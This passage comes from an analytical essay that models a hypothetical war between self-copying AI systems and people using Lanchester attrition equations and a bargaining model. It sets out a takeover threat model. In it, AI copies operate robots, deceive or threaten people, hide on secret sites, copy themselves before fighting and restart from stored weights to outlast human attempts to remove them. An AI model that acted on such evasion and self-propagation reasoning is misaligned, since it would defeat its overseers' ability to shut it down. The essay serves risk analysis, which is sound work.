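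| Estimate | Hardware | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Enough to train a human-level system, around 2036 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Dean | 6% of the leading developer's, in 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 copies, about 20 times as fast as human thought or faster |
| Epoch AI | What OpenAI used to run its models, in 2025 | 7 million workers (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | The whole world's, in early 2026 | 6.8 million workers |
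| Shiller | The whole world's, in the early 2030s | Possibly hundreds of millions of minds |

The two figures near 7 million don't confirm each other, because one is for a single company and the other is for the world. Even so, hardware is growing so fast that a tenfold error may shift the date by only a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

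Other forecasts also put the number of copies in the millions. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 collection, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As a thought experiment, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses.

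Developers may not want to use their training hardware this way because, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out, they need it to train the next model. Its very rough guess is that a developer would use 60% of its hardware to serve customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. This split lowers the total number of copies by less than half, since serving customers also means running copies. The split has a bigger effect on what the copies do, because most of them would be working for customers.

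### Teams of agents

Far fewer copies have worked together on a single project. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery by a team of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), 950 agents worked for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full time.

What the agents achieved is in dispute. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. Some biologists replied that finding an odd pattern is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found this pattern. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to their effectiveness.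 This kind of search is also easier than many other projects to divide among agents who hardly need to cooperate.

Much larger teams are still projections. Firstpost's *100 AI agents per worker* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, imagines the company having 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents in ten years. OpenAI's models already serve about a billion users, but copies that answer different people's questions are not a single force.

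### Machines, allies and shared aims

Software on a server cannot fire a gun. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could operate robots and military equipment remotely, and could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping them. Amodei adds that they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Both replies are reasonable, but they change which units to count. Shiller expects robots to make up only a small part of the AI population. If 300 million copies control 10,000 drones, the enemy has 10,000 targets to shoot down, so the number to square is 10,000, though the extra copies may make each drone more effective.

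Copies also depend on buildings that people can switch off or bomb. In Dean's example, destroying one chip stops 440 copies at once, although the weights survive if there is a duplicate elsewhere. Karnofsky accepts that this would be a serious problem for the AI systems and thinks they would need safe sites of their own, perhaps hidden or legally owned by human allies. They would then have some of the advantages of guerrillas, who are hard for a larger army to find.

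People would have AI systems on their side too. If half the copies defended people against the other half, the total number of copies would be little help in predicting who would win. Karnofsky answers that relying on AI systems for defence doesn't help people if those systems share aims and cooperate against them. His argument therefore depends at least as much on how united the copies are as on how many there are.

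There are reasons to expect some unity among AI copies. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so each should be good at predicting what the others will do. Developers also train agents to work in teams. But copies may receive different instructions or further training, and rival companies and governments will build different models. Even copies with identical aims would have to divide the work. A manager who suddenly gained a million employees would struggle to give them all something useful to do. However, more capable AI systems might act as supervisors, and organisations would have time to adapt if the numbers grew gradually.

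In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to show how much cooperation matters. A mob of twenty can overpower a man with six bullets, but not if everyone waits for someone else to go first. The larger groups of vervet monkeys that lost because too few members joined the fight had a similar problem. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together.

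Some critics accept that AI systems could take over but doubt that this would require hundreds of millions of copies. They see competition between governments as the greater danger. A government that feared falling behind a rival might rush an unsafe system into use, connect it to weapons and protect its data centres from attack. A much smaller number of copies would then already have the secure sites and military equipment that Karnofsky thought they would have to acquire. If so, low estimates of copy numbers are not very reassuring, and an attrition law, which starts from the size of each force, leaves out much of what would decide the outcome.

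### Many weak models or a few strong ones

Neither these writers nor the people who estimate how many AI copies there could be use Lanchester's laws. The RAND study of cheap autonomous aircraft applies the square law, but to machines that shoot at each other.

An online discussion of whether many weak models could beat a few strong ones uses a simple game instead. It assumes that every AI system obeys its owner and that the owners are fighting one another. One side has N weak models, and each has a chance p of stealing one coin per turn. The other side has a single strong model with a chance q of stealing C coins. On average the weak models take Np coins and the strong one takes Cq, so the weak side does better if

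N > Cq / p

For example, 1,000 models that each have a 1% chance of stealing one coin take 10 coins a turn on average, as does one model with a 50% chance of stealing 20. The weak models usually take between 7 and 13, while the strong one takes either 20 or nothing, so it has a better chance of ruining its opponent in one turn. The discussion does not conclude that either side is better in general, and suggests that a mixed force may be best.

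In this version, doubling the number of weak models only doubles what they take. One might expect the square law to appear if coins pay for running models, since a side that loses coins can then afford fewer attackers. Suppose that Red has R coins and Green has G, that both spend them on models, and that each coin's worth of models steals r coins per turn for Red and g for Green:

dR/dt = rR - gG

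dG/dt = gG - rR

Red gains whenever rR is greater than gG, and every gain increases its lead. A side outnumbered 3 to 1 therefore needs to be just over three times as effective, as under the linear law, not nine times, as under the square law. In an ordinary battle, equal losses hurt the smaller side more because they are a larger fraction of its force. Here each side keeps what it steals, so if both steal the same amount, neither is worse off. This is a toy model, but it suggests that contests over money or computers need not follow the square law even when every copy can attack freely.

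### Would they fight at all?

Having the numbers to win a war is not a sufficient reason to start one. Goldstein applies a standard model from political science, in which two sides with conflicting aims can either fight over a pot of resources or agree to divide it. If A wins a war with probability p and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot, fighting is worth, on average,

p(1 - d) to A and (1 - p)(1 - d) to B

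These shares add up to 1 - d, so an agreement leaves d for the two sides to divide. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any agreement that gives A between 40% and 60% is then better for both.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks that war between AI and humanity is fairly likely, because several things could prevent such an agreement. For example, the two sides may disagree about who would win. If both are 80% sure of victory, each expects 64% of the pot from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. Disagreement is especially likely here because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind. He does not mention Lanchester's laws, but uncertainty about the numbers exponent could also cause such disagreement. Suppose the copies outnumber their opponents 3 to 1 and the opponents are five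 times as effective. The copies should win under the square law and lose under the linear law, so the two sides could agree on both figures and still each expect to win.

A second obstacle is that the balance of power may change quickly. An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the AI systems once they are much stronger, and people who foresee this may prefer to fight while they can still win. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Rapid copying or sudden improvements in ability would make the problem worse.

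If war broke out, it might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have often observed limits that both sides could recognise, such as a border or a ban on poison gas. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own to protect by sparing human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and perhaps a territory for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would let AI systems trade with people, so both sides would have more to lose from a war. In the bargaining model, raising the cost of war from 20% to 40% of the pot doubles the range of agreements that both sides prefer to fighting.

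A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected in a comment that a disaster caused by far superior AI would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein limits his analysis to systems of roughly human power for much the same reason. When one side is vastly stronger, it would lose so little in a war that it has hardly any reason to bargain. Under the square law, numbers alone could create this situation. A side that outnumbers equally effective opponents 10 to 1 loses only 0.5% of its force in destroying them, compared with 10% under the linear law.

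## Adding copying to the attrition equations

Force ratios such as 10 to 1 describe the start of a war, but AI copies could keep multiplying while they fight. MacKay notes that the attrition equations can still be solved with school or first-year university mathematics when a force also grows in proportion to its own size. The calculations below use this kind of growth to represent copying. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured any of the rates.

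### A steady supply of reinforcements

The simplest case is a force that receives the same number of new units every day, as an army does from a training camp. Let Red receive P units a day and Green none:

dR/dt = P - gG

dG/dt = -rR

When Green has exactly P/g units, Red's supply replaces its losses. If one counts only the Greens above that level, the equations become the ordinary square law again, so Red wins if

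R > √(g/r) × (G - P/g)

Suppose r and g are both 0.01 and Red receives five units a day. This supply is worth 500 extra units at the start. A force of 600 Reds would lose to 1,000 Greens without the supply, but with it Red wins after about 240 days. About 1,200 reinforcements arrive in that time.

*Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom* (2022) treats reinforcement as a series of battles, with fresh troops arriving after each one. It points out that a commander who is going to lose can change the outcome with one extra batch of troops, and that the earlier the batch arrives, the smaller it can be. With 400 Reds instead of 600, Red is 100 units short on the first day. The shortfall grows by 1% a day, so after 69 days Red would need 200 extra units.

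In the basic square law, only the losing force can fall below zero if the calculation runs too long. Taylor (1982) showed in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for lanchester-type combat* that both forces can do so when there are continuous replacements or withdrawals.

### Copies that make more copies

Copying differs from a training camp because the supply depends on how many copies are left. Let A be the number of AI copies and H the number of people fighting them. Each copy puts a people out of action per day, each person destroys h copies per day, and the copies multiply at rate c:

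dA/dt = cA - hH

dH/dt = -aA

*Some Recent Contributions to the Lanchester Theory of Combat* (1962) models forces that also shrink through operational losses, which have causes other than enemy fire. The term cA is the reverse of these losses because it makes the force grow.

Taylor and Parry (1975), in *Force-Ratio Considerations for Some Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, found that one can often identify the winner without solving for either force, by following the force ratio. Call it x = A/H. Its rate of change is

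dx/dt = (dA/dt)/H - x(dH/dt)/H = ax² + cx - h

If the right-hand side is positive, x rises, which makes the right-hand side larger still, so x goes on rising until no people are left. If it is negative, x falls until no copies are left. The dividing line is where it equals zero, so A wins if at the start

A/H > (√(c² + 4ah) - c) / 2a

Without copying, the threshold is the square law's √(h/a). The table gives the threshold when a and h are both 0.01 per day, which makes one copy as effective as one person.

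| Time for A to double | c per day | Threshold for A/H | Fewest copies that beat 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0 | 1 | 1,001 |
| One year | 0.0019 | 0.91 | 910 |
| 30 days | 0.023 | 0.37 | 373 |
| One week | 0.099 | 0.10 | 100 |
| One day | 0.69 | 0.014 | 15 |

The condition for A to win can also be written as

aA² + cAH > hH²

This is the square law with an extra term. When copying is fast, the extra term is much larger than aA², and the condition is close to cA > hH. The copying side then only has to make copies faster than people destroy them, and how well each copy fights hardly matters.

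Under the ordinary square law, if A is outnumbered 10 to 1, it has to be more than 100 times as effective as its enemy to win. With copying, A can win when the two sides are equally effective if it doubles every week. At 100 to 1, it would have to double about every 17 hours. The copying rate A needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the odds rather than with their square.

Close to the threshold, a small difference in the starting number of copies has a large effect. With weekly doubling, 90 copies facing 1,000 people are gone after 23 days and have put only 14 people out of action. Starting with 110, the copies defeat all 1,000 people in 68 days and number about 9,400 by the end.

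The 90 copies would become 110 if they could copy themselves undisturbed for two days before the fighting began. Copying therefore gives A a reason to wait and H a reason to attack early. Taylor (1977), in *Optimal Commitment of Forces in Some Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, found a similar effect in ordinary armies, where the winning side does not always do best by committing as many units as possible at the start. In one of his examples, the winner's losses relative to the enemy's were slightly lower when it began with even numbers than when it began with a 4 to 1 advantage (0.420 against 0.437). The smaller force took longer to win, so it did more of its fighting after its relative effectiveness had risen tenfold.

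These results depend on two doubtful assumptions. One is that 1,000 people destroy ten copies a day however few copies are left to find. The other is that copying can continue at the same rate forever.

### A limit on hardware

Let K be the number of copies that A's hardware can run, and let copying slow down as the hardware fills up:

dA/dt = cA(1 - A/K) - hH

Without the last term, this is the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre Verhulst published in 1838 to describe populations with limited resources. Growth is slow when there are few copies to multiply or little room left, and fastest at A = K/2, where it equals cK/4. Therefore, while hH is greater than cK/4, A shrinks whatever its size.

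A thousand people destroy ten copies a day. Copies that double every week when they have plenty of spare hardware can keep up with these losses only if there is hardware for at least 404 copies (K ≥ 404). If they double every day, hardware for 58 copies is enough.

A shrinking force can still win if it reduces H quickly enough, because hH falls with every person lost. It doesn't win when the ceiling is low. With weekly doubling and K = 200, A loses to 1,000 people even if it starts with all 200 copies running. The copies last about 32 days and put about 30 people out of action, compared with 20 days and 20 people if they could not copy themselves. A high ceiling makes much less difference. With K = 1,000, A needs to start with about 112 copies to win, up from 100 with no ceiling.

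*Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* includes a different kind of ceiling, the size of force that a civilian population will tolerate. Civilian supporters make a force more effective, but they withdraw their support if it grows too large. In one pair of examples, Blue starts with a force of 2 and Red with a force of 1, and the two sides are otherwise equally lethal. Blue loses when both sides' ceilings are 1 and wins when both are 2. These are only sample runs, but they show that a low ceiling can outweigh an advantage in starting numbers.

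### Hidden copies

People may not know where the copies are running. Suppose they have to search, and that each person finds and removes a fraction s of the hidden copies per day. This is area fire, as in the ambush model, but the hidden side can now grow:

dA/dt = cA - sAH = A(c - sH)

dH/dt = -aA

The copies multiply only while c is greater than sH, regardless of how many there are. Under aimed fire, by contrast, a group below the threshold dies out no matter how fast it copies.

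If s is 0.0002, 1,000 people remove hidden copies at a rate of 20% a day. Copies that double every week grow at 9.9% a day, so their number falls. If they doubled every day instead, they would grow at 69% a day, and it would take nearly 3,500 people to stop them.

If the copies are declining, they can still win by putting enough people out of action. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating, as for the other laws, shows that this requires

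aA > s(H - c/s)²/2

With c = 0, this is the ambush model's condition for the hidden side to win. Copying in effect removes c/s people from the enemy's force, because it takes that many searchers just to keep the number of copies constant. If the copies double weekly, c/s is 495, and it takes about 2,550 initial copies to defeat 1,000 people, instead of 10,000 without copying.

A search also has to continue until the last copy is gone. If people stop after removing 99% of the copies, weekly doubling restores the original number in about 46 days. The equation may understate the difficulty because it treats s as constant, when the last few copies are likely to be the best hidden.

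### When both sides can copy

People cannot copy themselves, but they could run AI systems of their own. Strictly, people and their AI systems would be a mixed force. For simplicity, let all the units on side H be alike and multiply at rate b:

dH/dt = bH - aA

The equation for the force ratio becomes

dx/dt = ax² + (c - b)x - h

so only the difference between the two copying rates matters. If A doubles every week and H every two weeks, A needs a starting ratio of 0.19, not 0.10. If H is the one that doubles every week and A every two weeks, A needs 5.1.

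If both sides copy equally fast, the threshold is the same as in the square law. Copying multiplies both forces by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the same side wins on the same day as it would without copying, but with many more survivors. Without copying, 1,000 units beat 800 equally good ones in 110 days with 600 left. If both sides also double every week, the winner has about 32 million left, which is mainly a reason to cap growth in the model.

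With ceilings on both sides, the likely result is a stalemate. *War Duration*, a set of lecture notes, explains a 1999 model by Bellany in which each side refills a fixed fraction of its unused capacity per unit of time. With K₁ and K₂ for the ceilings of A and H, and c and b now for the fractions they refill, the equations are

dA/dt = c(K₁ - A) - hH

dH/dt = b(K₂ - H) - aA

Neither side can win if cb > ah, cK₁ > hK₂ and bK₂ > aK₁. The first condition means that resupply is fast compared with the fighting. The other two mean that each side's maximum rate of resupply exceeds the losses the enemy could inflict at full strength.

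If c and b are both 0.099 and a and h are still 0.01, the two sides reach a stalemate unless one ceiling is more than 9.9 times the other. With ceilings of 200 for A and 1,000 for H, the forces settle at about 100 and 990. A then loses and replaces about ten units a day, and H about one.

Bellany concluded that modern wars tend towards stalemate, which a side can break by attacking the enemy's sources of supply. In this example, destroying individual copies has no lasting effect, but H wins if it reduces A's ceiling from 200 to below 101. *Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom* also finds a stable stalemate when each side receives more reinforcements the fewer soldiers it has left.

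The evidence for Bellany's general conclusion is thin. He relied on figures for five American wars, in which each side's strength levelled off over time. According to *War Duration*, his equations reproduce this pattern only for the two sides' combined strength, and only if both sides are equally effective and resupplied at the same rate. The notes also express doubt that others would have drawn the same conclusions from the same equations.

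### Copies or machines?

So far, each hit has removed one copy. This assumption matters most when the amount of hardware is fixed and its owner can choose how many copies to run on it. Suppose that all the hardware together can put E people out of action per day, and that the owner divides it among N copies. Each copy then has an effectiveness of E/N, and their strength under the square law is

N² × E/N = EN

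Running ten times as many copies, each a tenth as effective, makes the force ten times as strong. Its total firepower is unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from people having to destroy ten times as many targets to do the same damage.

If a hit destroys a machine and all the copies on it, the gain disappears. Take ten machines:

| What one hit removes | Strength with 100 copies | Strength with 1,000 copies |
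|---|---|---|
| One copy | 100E | 1,000E |
| One machine | 10E | 10E |

In the second row, the number to square is the number of machines, which is ten. The gain also disappears if each hit removes one copy but a copy that is a tenth as effective takes a tenth as long to destroy.

A destroyed copy may not be a lasting loss, because the owner can start it again if its machine still works and the weights are stored somewhere. Armies similarly replace losses from a reserve. *Contributions to Lanchester combat theory* (1968) models two sides that each keep a constant fraction of their initial strength in the field and hold the rest back, and Atkinson, Kress and MacKay include the same kind of replacement. Unlike a military reserve, which eventually runs out, a file of weights can start any number of copies.

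Restarting changes the result for the 200 copies that lost to 1,000 people in about a month. In that calculation, only running copies could produce new ones, so growth slowed as their numbers fell. If A can instead fill its empty hardware from stored weights, its equation is the one in Bellany's model:

dA/dt = c(K - A) - hH

With c still at 0.099, A replaces 9.9% of its missing copies per day. It falls to about 100 copies and then slowly recovers as H shrinks. If the people have no reinforcements, A defeats all 1,000 of them in just under two years.

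Most restarts would be much faster than this. If each takes an hour and people stop ten copies a day, fewer than one copy is out of action on average. Stopping copies then has almost no effect, and people would have to destroy or disconnect the machines, or delete every stored set of weights.

For a force that can restart its copies, A in the equations should therefore be the number of machines, and c the rate at which it can add them. It can add machines far more slowly than it can copy software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, which means it doubled about every 179 days. At that rate, c is 0.0039 per day. With the same effectiveness as before, the threshold is 0.82, so the force would need about 825 machines to defeat 1,000 people. With no growth, it would need just over 1,000.

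A machine that runs hundreds of copies might be much more effective than one person, which would lower this number. But if a hit on a power line could stop a whole data centre, the unit would be the data centre rather than the machine, and A would have far fewer units. The growth rate is hard to carry over to a war, because OpenAI bought its computing capacity in peacetime from suppliers that depend on people. An AI force at war with people would have to capture those supply chains or build its own.
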